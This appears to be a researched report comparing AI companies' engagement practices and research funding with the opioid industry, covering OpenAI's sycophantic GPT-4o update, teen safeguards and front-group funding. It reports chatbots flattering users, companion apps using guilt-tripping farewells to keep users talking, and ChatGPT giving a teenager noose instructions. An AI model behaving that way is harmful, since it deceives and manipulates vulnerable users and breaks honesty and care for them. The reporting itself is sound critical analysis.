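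The accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, though some had said the model "felt" slightly off. Three employees told the reporters that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection, but OpenAI has less of an excuse if the employees are right.

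OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, even though its own published rules for the model discouraged it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Without one, the managers who made the decision had only the testers' impressions to weigh against good numbers. They relied on the numbers, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users immediately complained about absurd flattery. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at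 the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. In that statement, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let personality problems block a release.

But the rollback did not remove the problem. OpenAI went back only as far as GG, a version from late March, to keep its gains in maths, science and coding. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG became the default again for hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI replaced it in August with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking.

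### Targets for daily use

OpenAI began measuring how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, said this was controversial among colleagues who cared about research and did not see why use mattered. By April 2025, the share of people returning each day or week had become an important metric. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

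That defence is reasonable but incomplete. People do return to useful things, such as a good dictionary, but a company can't tell from a count of return visits whether someone came back because the last answer helped or because they have stopped talking to anyone else. A company that wants only healthy engagement has to measure separately whether it is healthy. In April 2025, OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of its release process.

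The conflict sharpened after GPT-5 came out. Some users found it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. Four employees said that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Customers could already choose a "friendly" personality, and OpenAI had announced erotic conversations for adults.

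A target for daily users does not by itself show that the company tuned its chatbot for engagement, because it could meet the target by winning new customers or building better tools for work. As the employees described it, the memo did not include a request to weaken any safeguard. But it does show that managers were treating a safer model's lack of warmth as a commercial problem. There is similar evidence in a leaked strategy paper from January 2025, which, according to the AI news site The Decoder, described ChatGPT as a "super assistant" that would compete with human interaction.

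OpenAI still presents more frequent use as progress. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) announced that the company's users had "deepened and expanded" their use over time. Most of the detailed evidence on engagement targets comes from OpenAI because it has published more about the subject and more of its staff have talked to reporters. This does not show that its competitors behave better.

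### Experiments on use, farewells and flattery

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI ran a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. They randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, then measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The researchers had expected that a humanlike voice might draw people in. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that voice made no difference, and that the people who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes.

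The second finding could mean that heavy use made people lonelier or that lonely people used the chatbot more, because participants chose how much to use it beyond the daily minimum. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it could not measure the effect of using one. The null result on voice is better supported because the researchers randomly assigned who used a chatbot with a voice.

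Developers of companion apps, which sell a chatbot as a friend or partner, have a more direct reason to prolong conversations. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School had an AI model play users who chatted with six popular apps and then said goodbye. Roughly four in ten of the 1,200 replies used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or ignoring the goodbye. One of the six apps, designed for mental wellness, used none of these tactics, so companion apps can be built without them.

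The Harvard team then tested the tactics on about 3,300 American adults. People engaged up to 14 times as much after a manipulative farewell as after a neutral one, though the baseline was so low that this may still be only a few messages. They stayed mostly out of curiosity or anger, and did not enjoy it. The tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app, so a company that judged the tactics only by conversation length could harm its own business.

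Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. In three experiments with about 2,400 people, participants received either sycophantic or less agreeable advice about a personal conflict. According to the summary in *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* (Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa, 2026), people preferred and trusted the sycophantic answers, became surer that they were right, and were less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship.

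This is the best evidence for the first link in the training loop because it shows that people reward answers that serve them badly. The word "dependence" in the paper's title overstates the experiments' findings. Participants said they would be more willing to use the sycophantic model again, which is much weaker than being unable to stop.

OpenAI helped design the MIT trial and had a commercial interest in its outcome, although the result on heavy use was unfavorable to the company. The Harvard and Stanford-led teams studied chatbots that anyone could use or buy access to. But only the developers can follow millions of users for months, so an independent study of long-term reliance would need their cooperation.

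Chatbots can also help people. In the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI, about 200 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders either used the chatbot for four weeks or were put on a waiting list. Those who used it improved more, and they reported a bond with it comparable to that with a human therapist. Bockting and colleagues point out that clinicians reviewed every message for safety, which a company could not do for a mass-market product.

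*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies. In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 3% (about 30 people) said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, so some of them might have recovered anyway. The review also describes a test of 29 commercial chatbots in which none responded adequately to a suicidal crisis. Chatbots designed by clinicians for the purpose did much better.

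### What 0.15% of users means

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, about 0.15% of its users had conversations that showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. A similar share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, this meant 1.2 million people in each of the first two groups and 560,000 in the third. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

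These numbers measure how many people a bad answer could hurt, not how many ChatGPT has harmed. Any product with 800 million users will reach many people who are already suicidal. Elbarbary and colleagues cite a survey in which 5.2% of American adults reported serious thoughts of suicide. If ChatGPT gave bad answers to only 1% of the 1.2 million, that would be 12,000 people every week.

OpenAI's weekly figure also reveals little about the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning over a year. That share could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people showed signs every week, to 7.8% (52 × 0.15%), if different people did each week. Rare signs are also hard to count. A detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 1,400 would add about 0.07 percentage points, nearly half of the reported rate. OpenAI called its estimates rough.

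OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these numbers. Outsiders could not have produced them, and the company must have expected the headlines. OpenAI searched its own customers' conversations, whereas Purdue took its under-1% figure for addiction from other people's studies.

OpenAI announced the estimates along with an improvement to its model. According to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut the answers that fell short of standards OpenAI itself wrote by 65% to 80%. Platformer, a technology newsletter, looked at an answer OpenAI had offered as a good reply to someone who preferred ChatGPT to people. The answer recommended human company, then closed by asking what made conversations with ChatGPT feel easier or better.

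Detecting distress does not guarantee that anyone will act on it in time. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing messages.

By September 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. If the rate of suicidal planning had stayed the same, it would have applied to about 1.5 million of them, but the improved model and a different mix of users could have raised or lowered it. In October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on teen use, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (Geo News, 2026) reports that teenagers spent under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break.

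The average is reassuring about most teenagers, but it does not describe the heaviest users, the group with the worst outcomes in the MIT trial. Among 10 million teenage users, just under 2% would be nearly 200,000 people. Time alone does not distinguish homework from reliance, so some of them may have spent those three hours on a school project.

### What companies tell parents and customers

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, for users aged 13 to 17, on 18 August 2026. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promised "stronger built-in safety protections", on by default, with break reminders and alerts to parents in some dangerous situations. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reported that ChatGPT would no longer use romantic language or terms of endearment with teenagers, which OpenAI said would reduce emotional dependence. OpenAI argues that teenagers should have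 broad access to AI, with protections suited to their age.

Much of the announcement describes what the company intended. It states that ChatGPT "should not" encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings, which is a rule and not a measurement of how often the model follows it. Parents would get alerts only in "limited high-risk situations". A careful reader could notice these qualifications, but a parent who saw only the headline's promise of a product "backed by protections" would expect more.

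The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested the promises. It had put ChatGPT through a set of tests on teenage accounts in July and early August, and it repeated them after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18. The tests produced mixed results:

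- ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual role-play.
- Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of such conversations.
- ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the occasions on which it should have referred a teenager to crisis help.
- Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13.

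Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports that the new version had mostly dropped the follow-up questions chatbots use to keep people talking, but kept other invitations to stay, even in a crisis.

OpenAI replied that most of the testing might have taken place before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). That could explain the missing alerts, but it doesn't obviously explain the missed referrals, which depend on the chatbot's answers rather than a parent's settings. The institute also says it confirmed that its accounts were in the new teen mode. Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates. This is a poor arrangement for a watchdog, though it makes the harsh verdict more believable here.

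Parents may also rely on the age ratings in app stores. Apple and Google base these mainly on the developer's own answers to a questionnaire about content such as violence, sex and gambling. Parents can learn little from these ratings about whether an app encourages users to depend on it. One lawsuit alleges that until mid-2024, Apple's store listed the companion app Character.AI as suitable for ages 12 and up.

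Other companies sell emotional support itself. Replika's maker advertises it as "the AI companion who cares". In August 2025 Slingshot AI launched a chatbot as "the first AI designed for therapy", after releasing a trial version to 50,000 users. Bockting and colleagues object that the company had run no randomised trial of the chatbot's benefits or side effects. Without a comparison group, even a test that large can show only that an app is popular, not that it treats anything.

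In this market, safety and companionship conflict. Altman has called emotional overreliance a "really common thing" among young people (Ortutay, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*). OpenAI restricts friend-like behaviour for teenagers as a safety measure, while it offers adults a friendlier personality as an improvement. Adults can reasonably have more freedom, but they can also be lonely.

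### How emotional reliance differs from opioid dependence

Emotional reliance on a chatbot does not involve the physical dependence that opioids cause. Nobody has shown that stopping causes physical withdrawal, and a long conversation cannot kill someone the way an overdose can. But chatbots can contribute to a death through what they tell someone who is already in danger. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, received instructions for tying a noose from ChatGPT before he died by suicide in April 2025.

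People do suffer when they lose a chatbot. Replika users were distraught when the company began charging for erotic messages, and some wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. The complaints about GPT-5 were similar. This distress shows attachment, but it isn't enough to show addiction, even if it looks a little like withdrawal. People also grieve when a favourite café closes or a friend moves away.

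Doctors have no agreed diagnosis of chatbot addiction, so researchers use questionnaires, hours of use or the emotional content of messages, which can produce very different results. Researchers in the FDA-ordered opioid studies had an established diagnosis, yet a change in how they applied it still cut one addiction rate to about a quarter. Computer scientists have published little on the problem. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found 10 on threats to users' thinking or mental health. Over four years, only two papers dealt with addiction. Psychologists publish elsewhere, so the total amount of research is larger than these counts suggest.

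Evidence on the most serious cases comes largely from news reports. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) covers 71 news articles about such crises, which describe only 36 separate cases. Of the 61 articles with enough detail, 35 reported a suicide, and just one drew on police or medical records. About half relied on chat logs or screenshots.

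These percentages count articles, so a death covered by ten newspapers counts ten times as much as a death covered by one. The articles can show that chatbots harm people but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar crises went unreported or would have happened anyway. The hospital files behind Porter and Jick's letter could likewise show that addiction occurred but not how often. They had the opposite bias, since they probably missed cases of addiction, whereas reporters seek out the worst cases.

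A company can also change a chatbot faster than a pill. Purdue took 14 years to replace OxyContin with a tablet that was harder to crush. OpenAI withdrew the HH update within days of releasing it. The same speed lets a company expose hundreds of millions of people to a bad change over a weekend, with no doctor in between to notice a problem.

### Grading the two charges

Critics who compare AI companies to opioid makers accuse them of designing chatbots for engagement and playing down dependence. The evidence for the first accusation is much stronger.

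Engagement-driven design is *documented* at OpenAI. The company has acknowledged that it trained a model on user ratings, gave favourable A/B tests more weight than its testers' doubts, and produced a sycophantic product as a result. It also acknowledges tracking return visits. The 5% target and the "Code Orange" remain *alleged* because they come from employees' descriptions of internal messages. For companion apps, the Harvard measurements document manipulative farewells, but they cannot show whether developers programmed these tactics, rewarded them in training or failed to notice them. It is *not shown* that any of these companies intended to make people dependent.

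An AI company would most closely match Purdue's conduct if it told customers that reliance was rare when it had no evidence or knew better. This has not been shown of OpenAI, which published its own estimate of emotional attachment and whose chief executive, Sam Altman, calls overreliance common among young people. Altman wrote that serious problems affected "a very small percentage" of users in fragile states. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this may understate the danger, since by some estimates 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. That range does not prove Altman wrong, because people prone to delusions do not necessarily develop them from using a chatbot.

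A more serious complaint is that OpenAI warned the public late. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher there, studied how vulnerable people used the company's technology. She says that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI did not acknowledge that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations until August 2025, after Raine's parents had sued. The timing is documented, but the claim that managers understood the danger years earlier and kept quiet is *alleged*. The claim that OpenAI oversold its protections for teenagers is also *alleged*, at least until someone repeats the disputed tests on accounts whose parental controls are known to be working.

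## Industry money in patient groups, universities and campaigns

Besides using sales staff and paid speakers, opioid makers gave money to patient groups, medical societies and the organisation that accredits hospitals, all of which doctors and politicians trusted more than they trusted a drug company. AI companies now fund university research, teacher training and child-safety work. Most of this funding is publicly disclosed, but OpenAI paid for one campaign whose supporters say they did not know the company was involved.

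### Why an independent voice persuades

In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. About three times as many students moved towards an article's view when they thought the source was trustworthy. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues reported that American internists who read summaries of invented drug trials were less willing to prescribe a drug if the summary said a company had funded the trial. They discounted careful trials as well as sloppy ones. A company can therefore lose credibility even when its evidence is good, which gives it a reason to let someone else make its case.

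A specialist whom a drug company pays to give talks may be sincere. Suppose a field has 100 pain specialists who each give two talks a year, and 20 of them believe that doctors exaggerate the danger of opioids. Audiences hear that view in 40 of 200 talks, or 20%. If a company pays those 20 specialists to give 20 talks each, audiences hear it in 400 of 560 talks, or 71%, even though nobody has changed their mind or said anything they don't believe. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner call this "industrial selection".

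### The American Pain Foundation

The American Pain Foundation described itself as the largest American organisation for pain patients. In 2010 it received nearly 90% of its $5 million in funding from drug and medical-device companies, according to ProPublica's *The Champion of Painkillers*, which found that the foundation's positions closely matched the companies'. The foundation argued that doctors underused opioids and that people overestimated the risk of addiction.

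After a Senate Finance Committee investigation, Senators Grassley and Wyden (2020) reported in *Findings from the Investigation of Opioid Manufacturers’ Financial Relationships* that Purdue gave the foundation about $3.6 million between 1997 and 2012, and that Endo, another opioid maker, gave it $5.9 million over a similar period. In its 1998 business plan, the foundation aimed to reduce the share of Americans who thought it was easy to become addicted to pain medicine. It sent Richard Sackler of Purdue updates on its work, which included lobbying and sending background material to 1,200 health journalists.

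In 2007 a Purdue official reviewed the foundation's draft talking points and suggested mentioning a moral obligation to treat suffering. A foundation employee revised the text accordingly. Purdue was therefore helping to write its ally's message as well as selecting the ally.

The foundation disclosed its funders. Marketplace's *Major pain-advocacy group dissolves* (2012) cites research by David Rothman of Columbia University that found only 25% of health advocacy groups posted their ties to the drug industry. By that standard the foundation was unusually open, though Kolodny complained that it acknowledged its funders in tiny print at the very end of its materials. According to ProPublica's *Senate Panel Investigates Drug Company Ties to Pain Groups*, the foundation dissolved in May 2012, blaming "irreparable economic circumstances", as the Senate opened its first inquiry.

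### Pain as the fifth vital sign

Medical societies had more authority with doctors than patient groups did. In 1996 the American Academy of Pain Medicine and the American Pain Society issued a consensus statement that endorsed opioids for chronic pain and described the risk of addiction as low. David Haddox, who had helped coin the term "pseudoaddiction", chaired the committee that wrote it. Governments that later sued Purdue say he was a paid speaker for the company at the time.

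Purdue and Endo together gave the American Pain Society more than $7 million, according to Senate figures. Those figures start in 1997 and 1998, so they cannot establish that money led to the society's 1996 statement, only that the companies supported the society generously after it had taken a position that suited them.

The society also campaigned for hospitals to treat pain as the "fifth vital sign", which nurses would record along with temperature, pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure. Instruments can measure the other four, but a pain score is the number the patient gives, usually from 0 to 10. Some patients did receive too little pain relief, and asking them about it was a sensible reform. The risk was that clinicians might treat a high score as an abnormal reading that needed a drug.

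In 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, introduced standards that required them to assess patients' pain. The emergency doctor Matt Bivens recalls nurses repeatedly reporting high pain scores to doctors, and posters telling patients they had a right to pain relief. The commission has since denied ever endorsing pain as a vital sign, but hospitals had a strong incentive to satisfy their accreditor.

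Purdue paid the Joint Commission $2.1 million, and several other drug companies also supported its work on pain. Most of the money arrived between 2000 and 2002, when the commission was preparing educational materials. The commission told clinicians in its pain guide that there was "no evidence that addiction is a significant issue" when patients received opioids for pain. In an email to CNN that Bivens quotes, a commission official later acknowledged that such reassurance had contributed to inappropriate prescribing.

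The early boom in OxyContin came before 2001, so the standards cannot explain it. They may have kept prescribing high afterwards, but the payments alone don't show how differently the commission would have acted without the money.

Industry money also reached the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members discipline doctors. Bivens reports that opioid companies paid the federation more than $250,000 to distribute 163,000 copies of a guide to prescribing opioids, about one for every six doctors in the country. According to a lawsuit by New York's attorney general, the guide described demanding a drug by name as a sign of pseudoaddiction. The federation stopped taking drug-company money after the Senate's 2012 inquiry.

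### What the Senate's totals include

Grassley and Wyden identified about $65 million in payments from opioid makers and related companies to tax-exempt groups since 1997, almost $30 million of it from 2012 to 2019. A narrower investigation by Senator Claire McCaskill covered five companies and 14 groups between 2012 and 2017 and found nearly $9 million, according to Mother Jones' *This Blistering Report Shows That Opioid Makers Funneled Millions*. These counts overlap, so they should not be added. The payments were a cheap form of promotion, since even the largest total is only about 4% of OxyContin's sales in 2002 alone.

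Some of the money had little to do with promoting opioids. The U.S. Pain Foundation said $2.5 million of the $2.9 million it had received went to help cancer patients pay for treatment, according to ISHN's *Report reveals pharma donations to pain management groups that promote opioid use*. Several drug makers told reporters they had set no conditions on their grants, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Even if that is true, a company doesn't need conditions if it funds groups that already agree with it. A group that depends on such grants also has a reason not to change its position. The American Chronic Pain Association received 90% of its 2014 revenue from opioid makers, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Nonprofits Helped Fuel the Opioid Crisis*.

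The senators sometimes claimed more than their evidence supported. They wrote that a video by this association singled out AstraZeneca's drug for opioid-induced constipation after the company had paid $215,000 for work on the condition, but their footnote shows that the narrator also recommended a competing drug.

### How Mallinckrodt built a coalition

Mallinckrodt, a large maker of generic opioids, sold 2.3 billion opioid pills between 2006 and 2014. In 2014 it told shareholders that it was under federal investigation, and that same year it founded the Alliance for Balanced Pain Management. *Understanding pharmaceutical industry coalitions* (Tavares, Wakefield and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's internal documents to trace how it founded the alliance.

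The researchers searched an archive of more than five million documents released in opioid lawsuits. They narrowed 6,635 initial results to about 130 emails, presentations and other documents from 2014 to 2017. Two reviewers independently sorted these using a list of tactics that tobacco and alcohol companies have used against regulation. Such a list makes similarities to tobacco easy to find, but the researchers also reported that Mallinckrodt recruited real organisations, whereas tobacco companies sometimes invented allies.

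Mallinckrodt's government affairs division wanted to present the company as a responsible manufacturer. It hired a public relations firm to help form and manage an alliance, and it sat on the steering committee with groups such as the American Cancer Society and the Partnership for Drug-Free Kids. Members agreed to lend their names to the alliance's public messages and to repeat those messages within their own organisations.

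Those messages covered access to pain treatment and the safe prescribing, storage and disposal of opioids. Much of this was good advice, but it presented overuse as a matter for doctors and patients and left out how companies had marketed the drugs. When the CDC advised doctors to be cautious about prescribing opioids for chronic pain, the alliance replied in a 2016 paper that patients did not have enough alternatives.

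In January 2016 Mallinckrodt handed the alliance to another nonprofit, the Alliance for Patient Access. The company's director of advocacy relations wrote that "the degree of separation from Mallinckrodt" would help people see the alliance as independent of its donors. Grassley and Wyden found that drug companies supplied 90% of the contributions and grants the Alliance for Patient Access received in 2017, including $75,000 from Mallinckrodt.

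Tavares and colleagues studied one alliance using only the documents that came out in court, and some of the plans in them may never have been carried out. They found no payments to two of the member medical groups, which may have joined because they agreed with the alliance's stated aims. The study shows what Mallinckrodt intended, but not whether the alliance changed any law or prescription.

### Who pays for AI research

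Cigarette makers similarly funded university researchers, giving them hundreds of millions of dollars through a council the companies had set up. The lawyers who controlled the money rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. Much of the resulting research was sound but unrelated to the harm from cigarettes. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, asked whether technology companies could gain similar influence over AI research.

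A study of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto found funding information for 149 of them. Of those, 77 (52%) had received grants or awards directly from a large technology company. The share among all 267 could be anywhere from 29% to 73%, depending on how many of the other 118 had received such funding. Among professors who had published on AI ethics, the figure was 19 of 33 (58%).

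Abdalla and Abdalla also reported that 32 of those 33 ethics researchers (97%) had some financial connection to the industry. This widely quoted figure is less informative because it includes student fellowships and old internships. Abdalla and Abdalla did not claim that companies meant to distort anyone's work, and noted that only lawsuits had revealed what tobacco companies intended.

Technology companies also fund AI conferences. At least two had sponsored NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, at the highest level every year since 2015. Technology companies also write many of the papers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed and colleagues found that 38% of papers at leading AI conferences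 had an industry co-author in 2020, up from 22% in 2000. These newer counts measure authorship rather than grants, so they do not update the 52%.

Companies usually announce their large grants. In March 2025 OpenAI promised a group of 15 research institutions $50 million in funding, computing power and access to its models. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has named Google, Microsoft and other technology companies as donors in notes on its AI articles.

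Disclosure sometimes fails in smaller ways. Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article in which 17 researchers argued that policymakers should have strong evidence before adopting far-reaching AI rules. Five of them, including a vice-president at Meta and several founders of AI companies, held company positions that the article did not list. A note added later disclosed that some of the researchers had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name the companies. The positions were not secret, but a legislator reading the article would have had to look them up.

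### Teachers and children

In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a large union, announced a $23 million academy to train teachers to use AI. Microsoft provided $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million and Anthropic $500,000. The companies gain an audience of teachers who may later choose AI products for their schools, much as drug companies gained from paying for doctors' courses on pain. In this case, however, the union named its sponsors and their contributions from the start.

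OpenAI committed $2 million to an international research network developing ways to measure AI's effects on children, according to its *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*. Common Sense Media (2026) listed Anthropic, Pinterest and the OpenAI Foundation among the funders when it launched the Youth AI Safety Institute, but didn't give amounts. The foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the critics' website *OpenAI Report Card*. The foundation's grants are therefore not independent of the company.

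The institute keeps control of what it publishes and bars its funders' current employees from its advisory board. Its harsh rating of ChatGPT for Teens is better evidence of its independence than these written rules.

### The coalition OpenAI sponsored

OpenAI's lobbyists fought a California children's chatbot bill that Common Sense Media co-sponsored, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then prepared competing ballot measures. Common Sense Media (2026) announced in January that the two had merged their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would require companies to identify young users and protect them from emotional manipulation.

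The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child-safety organisations to support the plan. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* cites a San Francisco Standard report that OpenAI was the coalition's only funder. According to the Standard, neither the coalition's messages to the organisations nor its website mentioned the company. One nonprofit leader called the emails "pretty misleading". Futurism reports that lawyers working for OpenAI had founded the coalition. OpenAI had reportedly pledged $10 million to promote the act, but it is unclear how much of this reached the coalition.

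OpenAI's role was on the public record. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form filed with California in January, lists the committee's full name, which includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". That satisfied a disclosure rule, but few people who receive an email about child safety will search state campaign records before replying.

OpenAI's sponsorship mattered because the company would have had to follow the new rules. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, and other groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. In August OpenAI supported a different children's chatbot bill, SB 1119, telling Newsom that the bill built on measures the company had long supported (OpenAI (2026)).

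### Money for AI safety

Critics make similar complaints about people who want stricter rules. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, distributes much of the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic. It gave $55 million in 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. Politico reported in 2023 that it was also paying for fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. Critics said this network directed attention to speculative disasters and to rules that would favour the leading AI companies. Companies also fund safety research directly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped start a fund of more than $10 million for it in 2023.

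Industrial selection applies to these donors too. A foundation that worries about catastrophic risk will support researchers who share its concern, and policymakers will hear from those researchers more often. Open Philanthropy published its grants, which makes this influence easier to examine but doesn't remove it.

OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and several other small groups that opposed its move towards a for-profit structure, because it suspected that competitors or billionaires were funding them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Ann O'Leary, who spoke for OpenAI and also signed its filing on the child-safety coalition, said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest. If OpenAI thinks the public should know who funds its critics, the same argument applies to the groups it funds.

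### Does funding change the conclusions?

The best evidence on how industry funding affects research comes from medicine. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research, Andreas Lundh and colleagues examined 75 papers on industry funding. Studies with industry sponsors were 27% more likely than others to report that a drug or device worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. This means that if 50 of 100 independent studies reached favourable conclusions, about 67 of 100 sponsored studies would. The usual measures of study quality did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their results less often.

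Some of this gap could be innocent, since companies may choose to test their most promising drugs. The gap also comes mainly from companies studying their own products, as opioid makers did. A professor with an unrestricted grant from Google has more freedom than a contractor running Purdue's trial. The review is therefore a good reason to check for bias in AI research, but it can't show how large that bias is. Abdalla and Abdalla did not measure this either, because they counted people who had received money but did not examine what those people concluded.

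Refusing all company support would also limit research. Ahmed and colleagues found that industry built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010, and few universities can afford the computing power to build their own. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that critical research is nearly impossible without access to company systems. This is a strong defence of researchers who take the access, but a weaker defence of companies, because they could provide it without choosing who gets it.

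### Open grants and a hidden sponsor

AI companies' funding of research, education and child-safety work is *documented*, largely because donors and recipients announce it. This funding has *not been shown* to have changed researchers' conclusions about the safety of AI.

OpenAI's sponsorship of the California coalition is also *documented*, in its own filing. The claim that the coalition misled the groups it recruited is *alleged*, since it rests on what recipients and reporters have said about its messages. If they are right, the coalition fits the definition of a front group more closely than the American Pain Foundation did in one respect, because the foundation printed its sponsors' names on its materials, even if in small type.

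## Why drug regulators acted late

The FDA strengthened OxyContin's label about 18 months after reports of abuse surfaced. It did not order long-term safety studies until 2013 or add their results to the label until 2025. Between 2002 and 2013, the DEA more than quadrupled the amount of oxycodone companies could make. Kolodny blames the FDA's close ties to industry. But both agencies also had limited powers, few staff and poor data, and many pain specialists sincerely believed that doctors were undertreating pain.

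### From the first reports to the 2025 label

GAO says reports of OxyContin abuse began to surface in early 2000, but the problem had started earlier. The Justice Department Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) reports that emergency-room visits for oxycodone overdoses more than doubled between 1998 and 2000.

| Date | What the FDA did | Time since early 2000 | What it knew by then |
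|---|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | Objected to a journal advertisement | A few months | Purdue was promoting OxyContin as a first treatment for osteoarthritis |
| July 2001 | Added a boxed warning about crushing the tablets | About 1½ years | People in several states were abusing the drug, and some had died |
| January 2002 | Asked outside advisers whether to narrow the approved use | 2 years | Nobody had measured how often chronic pain patients became addicted |
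| 2003 | Sent a warning letter about advertisements that played down the risks | 3 years | It had already objected to a Purdue advertisement in 2000 |
| July 2012 | Approved a risk-management programme for long-acting opioids | About 12½ years | It had had the power to require one since 2007 |
| September 2013 | Announced a narrower approved use and ordered long-term studies | About 13½ years | Doctors had begun to prescribe fewer opioids |
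| July 2025 | Ordered makers to add the study results to labels | About 25½ years | Two large studies had measured addiction and overdose |

The 2001 warning dealt mainly with people who crushed the tablets. The revised *OxyContin CII (Oxycodone HCl Controlled-Release) Tablets Package Insert* still described addiction in properly managed patients as "reported to be rare", but then acknowledged that nobody had the data to know whether it was.

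The FDA also changed the approved use, from pain lasting "more than a few days" to pain that needed round-the-clock treatment "for an extended period of time". Jenkins (2002) called this a clarification intended to stop doctors from prescribing OxyContin for minor pain. The new wording ruled out brief use, but it also covered people with chronic back pain, for whom the FDA had no evidence of long-term benefit. The agency did not delete a similar phrase from opioid labels until 2025.

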